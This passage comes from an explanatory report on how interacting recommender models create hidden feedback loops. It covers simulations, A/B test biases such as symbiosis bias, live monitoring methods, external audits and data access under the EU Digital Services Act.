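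People then interact and change their opinions, which range from 0 to 1. In one version, person u moves towards person v only if they already roughly agree:

new o_u = o_u + 0.2 × (o_v − o_u), if |o_u − o_v| < 0.2

Someone at 0.50 who meets someone at 0.60 moves to 0.52, but meeting someone at 0.80 has no effect. In the other version, people exchange evidence about a factual question. When someone accepts a friend suggestion, the new follow replaces one of their existing follows, chosen at random. Cinus and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination of recommender and settings, and compared them with runs without a recommender.

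They measured echo chambers by the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of the accounts they follow. Every recommender raised this correlation when homophily was above 0.5 and modularity was below 0.3, meaning that links between like-minded people were common but communities were still well connected to each other. With low homophily, the effect was generally very small.

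The effect was also negligible where echo chambers already existed. With homophily at 0.8 and modularity at 0.95, a recommender based on PageRank changed the correlation by −0.01 in one version and 0.00 in the other. This is consistent with the earlier explanation of why switching off Facebook's algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes, although these simulated networks started out divided rather than being divided by a recommender.

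The recommenders apply fixed formulas to the current network, and the control removes them instead of freezing them. The study therefore shows how an algorithm interacts with people's opinions, but it doesn't test how two learned components interact.

### Networks of language-model users

Other researchers have replaced the opinion formula with a language model. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 users with an average of five connections each. At each of 200 steps, one user writes a post about remote work. A language model plays each recipient. It receives the post, the recipient's current opinion and a description of how stubborn the recipient is, and returns an updated opinion.

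They tested two kinds of recommendation. One added 200 connections before the simulation began, and the other showed each post to four extra people. Both raised the average audience of a post from about five people to about nine. For each kind, the system chose people either by shared contacts alone or by both network position and similar opinions.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured polarization as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, so it could not exceed 1. It averaged 0.64 over ten runs without recommendations, and the four recommendation conditions raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. The 95% confidence interval was 0.013 to 0.095 for the smallest increase and 0.044 to 0.206 for the largest. Part of the increase came from people seeing more posts. When the researchers compared the conditions after equal numbers of exposures, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08.

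The study did not test the two kinds of recommendation together, so it can't show whether they amplify each other. Neither kind used a model that retrained, and the simulated users had no memory of earlier posts.

The language models also had their own biases. After reading a post from the opposing side, simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27% of cases with DeepSeek, 31% with GPT-4.1 mini and 40% with GPT-4o mini. Recommendations raised polarization in most combinations of topic and model tested, but by varying amounts. The amount of polarization in such a simulation therefore depends partly on which model simulates the users.

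### How much the assumptions decide

Changing one assumption about unfollowing affected the results of the friend-suggestion study more than the recommender did. Cinus and colleagues repeated some runs with people more likely to unfollow accounts they disagreed with. In a well-connected network, this raised the recommender's effect on the echo-chamber correlation from 0.08 to 0.76 when homophily was high, and from −0.03 to 0.64 when it was low. The finding that suggestions do little harm when homophily is low therefore holds only if people don't unfollow those they disagree with.

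Simulation results also depend on assumptions about how tastes change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) compares rules for this change based on different psychological effects. When people come to like what they see often, their simulated preferences move in circles. When preferences respond to rewarding and disappointing experiences, they swing back and forth. A tendency to return to an emotional baseline pulls preferences towards where they started. These differences appear even when the recommender has a perfect estimate of what each user likes.

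Even the choice of measure can reverse a simulation's conclusion. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce an earlier simulation of whether recommenders make people's choices more alike. Both versions paired users with similar tastes and measured how many items each pair had in common. The original study paired users by the recommender's estimates of their tastes, while Winecoff and colleagues at first used their true tastes.

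The two measures differed by one line in hundreds of lines of code. With the original measure, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal recommender would, but with the other, two standard recommenders made them less alike. Both measures are reasonable, so a tester should choose one before seeing the results, or report several.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

The most direct comparison over many rounds is with the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, some after seeing how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 13 language models. Each simulated person saw 48 song titles, read the lyrics of four songs and decided which to recommend. For each model, eight separate populations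 of 720 saw the songs in random order with their earlier recommendation counts, and eight saw them ranked by those counts.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far songs' popularity in these populations differed from their popularity when nobody saw any counts. The average difference was about nine times as large as among humans when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were ranked. In 15 of 16 human groups, the second half of the choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half did. The language models showed no such consistent improvement.

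These ratios are rough, because the humans listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked. With ranked songs, GPT-5 came close to the human result, while the small model Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far. More capable models generally followed the crowd less, so newer ones may do better, though they have not been tested. A simulation that uses a small, cheap model to play thousands of users is likely to exaggerate how firmly early hits stay on top.

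Each round in that experiment is a different person, who acts once. The best data on repeated behaviour by the same person come from Kuaishou. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity from 200 users and asked language models to predict what each would do next. Real users responded positively, for example with a like or a purchase, less than 10% of the time. The models overestimated engagement by 40% to 60%.

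The simulated users were also too similar to one another. Among real users, the variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people. For simulated users, this ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87. In a test of whether a recommender makes feeds more alike, such users could look similar before the recommender had any effect.

The models in this study received each person's real history before every prediction, so their mistakes could not build up. In a closed loop, each mistaken click would enter the history and the training data. *Diagnostic-Guided Dynamic Profile Optimization* warns that an error in a simulated user's initial profile can persist and make the simulated user's behaviour diverge further from the real person's over time. The Kuaishou figures therefore don't show how large the mismatch would become after months of retraining.

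A particular problem is that simulated users refuse too rarely. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares language-model shoppers with real purchase outcomes and finds that the distortion is concentrated among people who didn't end up buying. A recommender that learns from these simulated shoppers would get too little evidence about what people don't want.

Simulated users can also understate effects. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of real headline experiments, and found that raw language-model responses recovered only 39% of the effect on humans. At that rate, if a new headline raised clicks by 10 percentage points among real readers, the simulation would show a gain of about 4 points.

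The models reacted too strongly to crowds and too weakly to headlines, so no single correction factor will work. Persson closed the gap by calibrating the models' responses against human ones. But calibration needs human data about a comparable change, and no such data exist for months of interaction between two unreleased models.

### Which conclusions survive

Simulations are more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting the size of an effect, because some errors affect all the designs equally. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting people to engage with news, using 13,835 simulated users over 20 steps. Adding two news posts to a 40-post feed raised news engagement from 0.027 to 0.227 actions per step. Adding four raised it to 0.363, and placing two at or near the top of the feed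 raised it to 1.618.

A field study with real people also found that adding news increases engagement with it. The study didn't test moving news to the top, so the claim that position matters most still rests on the simulation. The feeds were also random and did not learn from users. A ranking of designs is more trustworthy if it holds under several rules for choice and taste. For example, when Weng and colleagues lowered the adoption rate, their ranking of restaurant recommenders by segregation stayed the same.

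Simulations can also show that a threshold exists and what it depends on, but its position is less certain. Suppose two recommenders each add 0.4 cycling videos for every one a person watched the day before. Together they add 0.8, so viewing settles. If simulated users respond 50% too strongly, the total becomes 1.2 and viewing grows without limit. The simulation would correctly show that the combined influence matters, but would wrongly predict that this platform is unstable. A tester can therefore report the range of user behaviour over which the system stays stable.

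Simulations can most firmly show that an effect is possible. One sound simulation in which two models narrow feeds together, although each passed its own test, is enough to show that separate tests can't rule out narrowing, even if the simulated users are very simple. If a simulation produces no narrowing, the effect might still appear with different users or a longer run.

### Why a simulation can't measure the harm

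Estimating the harm on a live platform requires at least three quantities:

harm = people affected × extra exposures per person × harm per exposure

A simulation of a recommender mainly estimates how much more harmful content each user will see. Suppose it predicts that two new models will together show vulnerable teenagers ten more videos about extreme dieting each month. It can't estimate how many such teenagers there are or how much each video hurts them, because the tester would have to enter those numbers. If each of these three quantities could be three times too high or too low, the estimate of total harm could be 27 times too high or too low.

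The people at greatest risk are the hardest to simulate. If one user in 10,000 is in serious danger, a simulation with 10,000 users will contain about one such person, and a language model may make that person behave like everybody else. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which generates a daily life for simulated users, acknowledges that these lives may lack rare events and sudden changes in preference. Such events, like a bereavement or a relapse into an eating disorder, can determine whether ten more videos do any damage.

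## How can a platform detect them in live operation?

A platform can test its models on real users instead of guessing how they will behave. The standard method is an A/B test, which gives a random group of users a new version of a model and compares them with users who keep the old one. But when both versions retrain on the same interaction log, the test can miss most of the new version's effect.

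Suppose a video service tests a new ranker on half its users, and this ranker promotes videos about extreme dieting. Clicks on those videos enter the shared log. The old ranker then retrains on that log and begins to promote the same videos. Exposure to them rises in both groups, so the difference between the groups stays small.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. It arises when the algorithms in a test learn from each other's data. They argue that a test should include the feedback loop within each algorithm but suppress the loop between the two, because the platform will normally keep only one algorithm after the test.

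### The effect wanted and the effect measured

The platform needs to know the total effect, which is the outcome if everyone had the new algorithm minus the outcome if everyone had the old one. In each of those scenarios, the algorithm would learn only from data it had helped produce, whereas in an ordinary test both algorithms learn from a mixture of the data each helps produce.

Brennan and colleagues describe the difference with a simplified model. β_a is the direct effect of algorithm a on its users. γ_ab is the effect on those users of data from people who have algorithm b. The new algorithm is 1 and the old one is 0. If half the users have each algorithm and everyone's data count equally, then

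total effect = (β₁ − β₀) + (γ₁₁ − γ₀₀)

measured effect = (β₁ − β₀) + ½(γ₁₁ + γ₁₀ − γ₀₁ − γ₀₀)

Suppose, using invented numbers for the dieting example, that people see 8 dieting videos a month under the old ranker and 9 under the new one, before either ranker learns from other users. Learning from the new ranker's users adds 12 videos a month under either ranker, and learning from the old ranker's users adds 2. People would see 21 videos if everyone had the new ranker and 10 if everyone had the old one, so the total effect is 11. In the test, the mixed data add 7 videos to both groups, so the new ranker's group sees 16 and the old ranker's group sees 15, a measured effect of 1.

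Brennan and colleagues compare this "naive" test with three alternatives. In a data-diverted test, each algorithm trains only on its own users' data. A cluster-randomized test groups similar users and assigns each group to one algorithm, so most of the relevant data come from people with the same algorithm. In a user-corpus co-diverted test, the platform divides both users and items, and each half of the users sees only its own half of the catalogue.

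| Design | New ranker | Old ranker | Measured effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 16 | 15 | 1 | ½(γ₀₀ + γ₁₀ − γ₀₁ − γ₁₁) = −10 |
| Data-diverted | 15 | 9 | 6 | ½(γ₀₀ − γ₁₁) = −5 |
| Cluster-randomized | 20 | 11 | 9 | naive bias × share of influence that crosses clusters = −2 |
| User-corpus co-diverted | 15 | 9 | 6 | data-diverted bias + effect of the smaller catalogue = −5 |

The cluster row assumes that 20% of the influence between users crosses between clusters. The last row assumes that halving the catalogue has no effect of its own. If one algorithm benefits more than the other from a large catalogue, the co-diverted test has a further bias.

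Data diversion still underestimates the effect because each ranker learns from half as many people as it would after a full launch. Unequal groups make this much worse. Suppose only 5% of users have the new ranker. Their data add 5% of 12 videos, or 0.6, while the old ranker's users supply 95% of 2, or 1.9. The new ranker's group then sees 9.6 dieting videos and the old ranker's group sees 9.9, so the harmful ranker looks slightly safer. Brennan and colleagues cite the remedy of comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else on the old algorithm, outside the analysis.

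Clustering keeps all the data but makes the result less precise. By a rough calculation in the paper, the error grows by a factor of √(N/C) when N users form C equal clusters. For a million users in 100 clusters, the error would be 100 times as large. This is close to a worst case because the calculation treats each cluster as a single observation.

Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 1,000 items, with pairs of algorithms competing under each design. In the worst cases, the naive test exaggerated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. In the main comparison, all three alternatives reduced the bias. Co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, though clustering did not add a bias in the opposite direction. This ranking changed with how distinct the groups of users were, and in one comparison co-diversion became the most biased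 design, so a platform can't use the same design for every test.

### Evidence of symbiosis bias on live platforms

The clearest field evidence comes from a test that Brennan and colleagues analysed on a global recommender with millions of users. The platform assigned whole countries to one of two versions, and the new version boosted recently published content. For each country, the researchers measured how much people's past engagement overlapped with that of people in the countries with the boost.

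In the countries without the boost, engagement with recent content rose more where this overlap was greater, while overlap made almost no difference in the countries with the boost. Symbiosis bias would produce this pattern. The boosted version collected reactions to new posts, and the other version used those reactions to recommend the posts to similar people elsewhere.

The comparison relies on a correlation between countries, before and after the change. Countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends or share links. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't fully rigorous causal evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that one algorithm influenced another's recommendations through a shared log, which the field studies described earlier could not show.

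The bias can also favour the existing system. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), a paper from the games company Roblox, reports that real tests often underestimate a new variant that receives little traffic, because the existing system has shaped most of the data. The live tests of Kuaishou's OneRec may be biased in either direction, since the old and new systems contributed to the same log.

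A compromise is to share only part of the log. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at an advertising company whose models choose an advertisement and bid for the space to show it. When the new model trains, a filter keeps an entry from the old model's log only if the two models roughly agree about it. For example, with 30 advertisements to choose from, it might keep an entry only if the new model would have ranked the chosen advertisement in its top three. The filter can also drop entries where the old model bid much more than the new one would have.

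In a live test, filtering kept measures such as the click rate closer to those of an interference-free reference model than full sharing or complete separation did. The best settings varied between deployments, so each company would have to find its own. The filter also removes the cases in which the models disagree most, so a platform that wants to know how one model disturbs another should examine those cases before discarding them.

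### When a shared log still identifies the better algorithm

Sometimes a platform only needs to know which algorithm is better. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) work out when a test with shared data correctly identifies the better one. This depends on whether the worse algorithm explores too much or too little.

A "greedy" recommender always shows the item with the best average result so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a mediocre item after a few unlucky results elsewhere, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. If it shares a log during a test with a recommender that keeps trying uncertain items, it benefits from those trials without showing its own users the failures. Li and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs. The exploring recommender has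 higher regret, so the greedy one wins the test. After the launch, the exploration stops and the greedy recommender performs badly.

The test gives the right answer when the worse algorithm explores too much, meaning that it keeps showing poor items even when it has plenty of data from its rival. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of algorithms, and their simulations agree with both proofs.

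They also propose a warning rule for tests that gradually shift traffic to the new algorithm. If the overall average falls as the algorithm that looks better receives more users, that algorithm may actually be worse. For example, suppose 72% of users are satisfied with a new recommender and 70% with the old one when each has half the traffic. If those rates held, moving the new one to 90% of traffic would raise overall satisfaction from 71% to 71.8%. A fall to 66% would suggest that the new recommender had been relying on the old one's exploration.

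The rule compares different weeks, so a holiday or news event could cause a false alarm. It can also miss a reversal if the platform stops increasing traffic too early, because even a small share of exploring users may supply enough data. The proofs assume that each item has a fixed average reward, so they don't cover people whose tastes change. A test that identifies the better algorithm can still badly misjudge the size of the difference, which matters when the outcome is harm.

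### A two-by-two test for interaction

An ordinary A/B test compares two versions of one component. To find out whether two components have a joint effect, a platform can run the four-run test described earlier on live users. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the outcome be the share of harmful items in people's feeds:

| | Ranker frozen | Ranker learning |
|---|---|---|
| Generator frozen | 2% | 3% |
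| Generator learning | 3% | 9% |

I = 9 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 5 percentage points

Each component adds 1 point when it learns alone, so exposure would reach 4% if the two effects simply added together. The other 5 points of the increase appear only when both components learn at the same time. An ordinary test of either component, with the other frozen, would have shown an increase of 1 point, and both teams might have approved their models.

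The choice of scale can matter. Learning alone multiplies exposure by 1.5 in each case, so the expected result is 4.5% if effects multiply, rather than the 4% expected if they add. The result of 9% is well above both. If it had been 4.5%, the interaction would have been half a percentage point on the additive scale and zero on the multiplicative scale.

The sum measures an interaction only if each of the four groups has its own log. With a shared log, the generator in the "generator learning" group would also train on reactions from the group where both components learn. If sharing the log raised exposure to 5% in each group with one learning component and lowered it to 7% in the group with two, the sum would be 7 − 5 − 5 + 2 = −1, and the components would seem to weaken each other's effects slightly.

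The groups also need to be the same size. If the group with two learning components had four times as many users, its models would have four times as much data, and the sum would include the effect of the extra data as well as the effect of both components learning at once. Even with equal groups, each model learns from fewer people than it would after a full launch, so the sum may differ from the interaction on the whole platform.

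The length of a test matters because an interaction can take several rounds of retraining to appear. In the earlier example of two recommenders that promote cycling videos, viewing starts at 2.2 videos a day. After one round of retraining, it rises to 2.92 if only one recommender learns and 3.64 if both do. The interaction is 3.64 − 2.92 − 2.92 + 2.2, which is zero. It is 0.86 after the second round and 2.42 after the third. A test that ended after one round would have found no interaction, although viewing in this example grows without limit when both recommenders learn.

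Chance still affects the results even with many users, because everyone in a group shares the same models. As in a simulation, the platform should therefore run several separate copies of each combination, or at least two identical groups to see how far they diverge. With five copies of each combination, the test needs 20 logs, and each model has a fifth as much data.

Some effects will still spread between the groups. Creators who do well in one group may post more videos, which reach every group, and a notification model trained on everyone's data can carry effects from one group to another. Engineers can freeze the other models or divide them by group, but they can't give each group its own creators and friends. The test also deliberately leaves some people in a condition that may harm them, so it needs to stop when exposure reaches a set limit.

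### Signs of a hidden loop in ordinary operation

Running 20 separate systems all year would be impractical, so a platform also needs signs to watch for between tests. A platform that watches for falling accuracy can miss a feedback loop, because the loop can make a model look more accurate.

*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) shows this with a simulated service that estimates house prices. With probability p, a buyer and seller agree on a price near the estimate; otherwise, the house sells at its original price in the data. A second number, s, sets how widely prices scatter around the estimate, so a low s means people follow it closely. The service regularly retrains on recent prices. When people used the estimates often and followed them closely, the model's measured accuracy rose towards 100%, because prices had come to match its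 predictions.

Khritankov proposes three checks. Engineers should ask whether the training data come from people who rely on the model's predictions. They should then estimate how often people follow the predictions (p) and how closely (s), and treat a loop as possible if p is above 0.5 and s is below 1. Finally, they can look for a loop in tests or a simulation before launch.

The thresholds are rough. When 75% of people used the estimates, accuracy approached 100% for a simple linear model when s was below 1.25, but for a more flexible model only when s was below 0.5. In a recommender, p might correspond to the share of viewing that starts from a recommendation, which a platform can measure, but s has no obvious equivalent.

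Khritankov suggests running a simple baseline model alongside the main one during live operation. If the baseline's accuracy keeps improving, the system's influence may be making the data easier to predict. This check can raise false alarms, since people's behaviour also becomes easier to predict for other reasons, such as shopping for presents in December.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems*, work out in more detail what to track. Their main quantity is the prediction error, the actual outcome minus the predicted one. They prove that, under certain conditions, the errors either gather ever more tightly around zero, which they call a positive feedback loop, or spread out without limit, which they call error amplification.

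A platform can track either process by measuring the standard deviation of the errors and the share of errors very close to zero. If the standard deviation falls from 10 to 6 to 3 over three quarters with no change to the model's design, engineers should find out whether the model has improved or its users have become more predictable. In simulations by Veprikov and colleagues, errors shrank when people followed every prediction exactly, grew when people used every prediction but deviated widely from it, and stayed about the same when only 10% of outcomes depended on predictions. The simulations used artificial data and linear models, so it is unknown how clear these signs would be in a large recommender.

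Noise in user behaviour doesn't necessarily stop a feedback loop. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) added random variation to Jiang and colleagues' model, in which each click strengthens an interest. In their version, interests still grow without limit if the system keeps showing the same items and the noise is bounded and averages zero. More noise slowed the growth in simulations. A platform therefore shouldn't dismiss a slow trend just because individual behaviour looks erratic.

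People can also lose an interest altogether, and this does limit the loop. Suppose each step changes an interest by 0.005 on average. If people completely reset it once in 100 steps, Khritankov and Pilkevich's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5 on expected interest, which means a 62% chance of a click. If they reset it once in 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, or a 99% chance. So the limit may be too high to protect anyone. The simulation follows a single user, and a platform would have to use its own data to measure how often real people lose interests.

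### Telling the model's influence from outside events

Interest in a topic can also change because of the news, the weather or another company's app. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues propose a detector that distinguishes such changes from those a model causes. It replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If the incoming data repeatedly shift with the pattern, the predictions are probably responsible.

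A video service could promote cycling to one random group of users and cooking to another, then swap the topics every two weeks. A cycling race on television would raise interest in both groups. If searches for cycling rose mainly in whichever group had recently been shown more cycling videos, the recommendations would be the likely cause.

In tests on simulated data, the detector raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs without a feedback loop. A common alternative that monitors for rising errors missed the loop every time, because the loop didn't make the model less accurate. Another that monitors the incoming data found nearly all the loops when paired with a model that caused them, but it can't distinguish loops from outside changes.

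Gower-Winter and colleagues found that their detector works best before a loop has settled. Once people's behaviour has stopped changing, there is little left to detect, even if the loop has left them much worse off. The detector also failed on a dataset in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class, which is worrying because serious harm is rare too. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions. These are harmless when they swap cycling for cooking, but no platform should promote self-harm content to find out whether people come to seek more of it.

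None of these monitoring methods identifies which component started a loop. A platform could get some evidence by releasing model updates on random dates. If clicks on reviews change after each update to the product model, but not in other weeks, the product model is probably affecting the review model's data. This takes far fewer resources than the two-by-two test, but it can miss effects that build up slowly over several releases.

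### Exposure, averages and the people at the extremes

A platform can also directly monitor what people see. Useful measures include the number of topics and authors in each person's feed, the share of harmful items, and how concentrated attention is across the catalogue. Unlike clicks, these measures can show that a feed is narrowing while engagement stays high.

Averages can hide serious changes. Suppose 1% of the items in the average feed are harmful. A year later, the average is still 1%, but the figure is 0.8% for 99% of users and 20.8% for the rest. A platform should therefore track exposure among the most exposed 1% and 0.1% of users, and the number of users whose exposure exceeds a fixed threshold.

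Small samples create false alarms at these extremes. If each item has a 1% chance of being harmful, about 10% of people who see only ten items will see at least one harmful item, which puts their exposure at 10% or more. Platforms can reduce these errors by requiring a minimum number of views and checking whether the same people stay above the threshold for several weeks. The measure also depends on a classifier that labels content as harmful. If engineers update the classifier, exposure can appear to jump overnight, so they need to relabel a sample of old items with the new version.

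Exposure can drift too slowly for any single test to detect. Suppose a platform launches 20 changes in a year, and each raises the share of harmful items by 0.05 percentage points. Every test might find no significant difference, although together the changes add one percentage point. The platform can detect the combined effect with a long-running holdout group, a random set of users who stay on an older version of the system for months and are compared with everyone else.

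The meaning of the comparison depends on how the holdout's models are trained. If they stay frozen, they can't learn from the new system's data, but they get worse at handling new videos and slang, so the main system may look good only because the old one is out of date. If they retrain on the shared log, they stay current, but symbiosis bias can hide the difference between the systems. If they retrain only on the holdout's own data, that group must be large enough to provide sufficient training data, and the fair comparison is with an equally large group that has the new system and a separate log.

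Holdouts also share creators with everybody else, so the comparison misses changes in what creators post, as in the field experiments described earlier. Some people will leave the service during the year. If the most harmed leave first, data from the remaining users will understate the harm, so the platform needs to keep counting people who leave. It also shouldn't withhold urgent safety fixes from the holdout, even though applying them makes the comparison harder to interpret.

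A holdout shows the combined effect of a year's changes but not which change, or which pair of components, caused it. Engineers could find out by restoring the old components one at a time and in pairs, using separate logs.

### Finding possible loops before there are data

All these methods need data, and someone has to decide what to look for. Hazard analysis, which comes from safety engineering, starts with the harm to avoid and works backwards through the ways a system could cause it. Engineers can begin this analysis before a component exists.

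*Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) treats a recommender as a controller, like a car's autopilot. Its actions are the items it shows, and its feedback is how people react to them. Safe control requires four things: a goal that includes safety limits, actions that can affect the outcome, a model of how the outcome responds, and feedback that reveals what is happening. An autopilot can measure its distance from the next car, but a recommender that should avoid making someone depressed usually observes only clicks and viewing time.

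Liu and Dean trace well-known failures to gaps in these conditions. In 2018, Facebook prioritized posts that attracted long comments, and its internal reports later found that this had increased toxicity. Liu and Dean attribute the increase to a poor model of how people would respond. YouTube Kids relied on viewers to flag disturbing videos, but young children often couldn't recognize or report them, so the feedback was inadequate. Facebook's system showed job and housing advertisements unequally by race and gender, partly because its goal of choosing the people most likely to click conflicts with showing such advertisements equally.

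Their analysis, which they call preliminary, covers only the loop between one recommender and its user. To look for hidden loops, engineers would need to draw every component, with arrows showing what it can change and what data it receives. On X, for example, this diagram would show the loop described earlier between the follow list and the ranker, which might not appear in full on either team's own diagram.

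For each arrow, the engineers ask what would happen if the information were wrong, late or missing. If a moderation model wrongly removes recovery videos for people with eating disorders, the ranker gets no reactions to them and may fill the space with dieting videos. The team can record which posts moderation removed, so that the ranker's engineers don't mistake missing reactions for a lack of interest.

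*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied an established version of this approach, System Theoretic Process Analysis, to three kinds of AI: linear regression, reinforcement learning and generative models. The main steps worked with only a few adaptations. But an interview study of 30 practitioners, *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, found that such methods are hard to fit into fast-paced machine-learning work. If teams release new models every week, a diagram can be out of date soon after engineers finish it.

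Hazard analysis also produces many false alarms, because it shows that an effect could travel along a path but not how strong the effect would be. It misses paths that nobody thinks to draw, such as creators copying what works on another platform. In practice, it is most useful for choosing what to test. Ten components form 45 pairs, far too many for separate two-by-two tests, but a diagram might show that only four or five pairs share data and can affect the same serious harm.

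## How can outside auditors and regulators detect them?

Engineers inside a platform can freeze a model or give it a separate log, while people outside usually see only the feed that all the components produce together. Outsiders can control how an account behaves or alter the page a person sees, but they can't normally change what the models in between learn.

### Artificial accounts, donated histories and browser tools

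In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what a platform recommends to each one. If the accounts differ in only one behaviour, researchers can tell whether that behaviour changed the recommendations. Most of the audits of Twitter, X and YouTube described earlier used this method.

An audit of an account's records can't separate the effects of the candidate generator from those of the ranker, because both work behind the same feed. If a clock-repair video never appears, the records look the same whether the generator failed to list it or the ranker gave it a low score.

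Artificial accounts can separate surfaces, which are the places where a service makes recommendations, such as the feed, the search page and the box of suggested friends. But an account that uses only one surface can miss a loop that runs across several. Suppose auditors run four sets of accounts on a social app for a month and measure the share of posts about extreme dieting, with these invented results:

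| | Ignores friend suggestions | Accepts friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolls past dieting posts | 2% | 3% |
| Lingers on dieting posts | 4% | 12% |

An audit of the feed alone would find a rise of 2 percentage points, and an audit of friend suggestions alone would find a rise of 1 point. Adding both to the baseline gives 5%, but accounts that linger on dieting posts and also accept suggested friends see 12%. Each new friend supplies more dieting posts to linger on, and lingering brings suggestions of similar friends. This loop can't start in an account that never accepts a friend.

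Even with all four sets of accounts, an audit wouldn't show that two models had learned from each other. The app uses each account's current friends and history as inputs, so models that aren't being retrained could also produce the 12%. As in the feed experiment on X, the accounts are too few to affect retraining, so all four sets receive recommendations from the same models.

Donated data come from real people who download their own histories, which can cover years and several services, and give them to researchers. If the histories show when and on which surface each click happened, researchers can check whether new friends usually came before a change in the feed. But someone who starts a diet may befriend other dieters and watch dieting videos without any influence from the app. Researchers can therefore use donated data to choose which components to test, but not to separate their effects.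 Downloads may also leave out posts that the person scrolled past.

A browser extension can hide or reorder the posts a platform sends before they appear on a person's screen. Researchers could hide the friend-suggestion box for a random half of their volunteers, and move dieting posts to the bottom of the feed for a random half of each group. This would test whether friend suggestions and the feed reinforce each other among real people instead of artificial accounts.

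However, an extension can't retrieve posts that the generator never supplied, and it generally doesn't work inside a phone app. It also doesn't change how the platform's models learn, so auditors can use it to separate the effects of different surfaces but not the learning of different components. It may also add errors to the log, which could record a post as first in the feed when the person saw it last.

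### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to look further inside online services. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of services covered in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

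These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content, damage to elections and serious harm to people's mental health. They must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling. Regulators can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

Article 34 lists what a risk assessment must consider. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* has separate entries for recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", content moderation, advertising systems and data practices. The list doesn't explicitly mention how these affect one another, but the general duty covers risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems", which seems broad enough to include interactions between them.

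An audit could also include experiments, since the EU's audit regulation, reproduced by Eurlexa, counts "testing performed" as evidence, alongside documents, databases and interviews. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) found significant inconsistencies in the first audits of recommender systems because platforms and auditors had developed their own definitions and methods. Stiftung NV, a German think tank, points out that audits and risk assessments are snapshots of platforms that keep changing. If a platform retrains a model weekly, the model is updated about 50 times between annual audits.

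### Access to a platform's own data

Article 40(12) lets researchers obtain data that are already public on the platform, and Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national authority request non-public data to study systemic risks. The non-public data can include people's networks of relationships, the content they saw and how they engaged with it, according to VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025). The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) add that platforms should supply documentation, such as changelogs and descriptions of the data's architecture.

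Such data could help researchers distinguish the effects of different components, which the other methods can't do. With a log of the candidates that the ranker rejected, they could find the stage at which the clock-repair video disappeared. If the documentation dated each model's releases, they could check whether updates to one model regularly changed the data that another learned from. This would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because a platform may update several models at once. Article 40 grants access to data but not the power to make a platform freeze a model.

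National authorities had received 49 applications for access to non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by September, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarized by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers must apply separately for each platform they want to study, which is a particular obstacle to studying loops between services.

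In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's failed application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the EU's portal opened. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator, which handles TikTok, rejected the request on five of seven grounds. The team could not even prove that its members were university researchers, because its documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.

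Access to public data was also an issue in the Commission's first fine under the Act, against X. Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access* reports that the Commission treated access costs as an unlawful restriction, particularly where researchers had no alternative, and rejected X's refusal to give access to researchers from outside the EU. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

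### Enforcement in 2026

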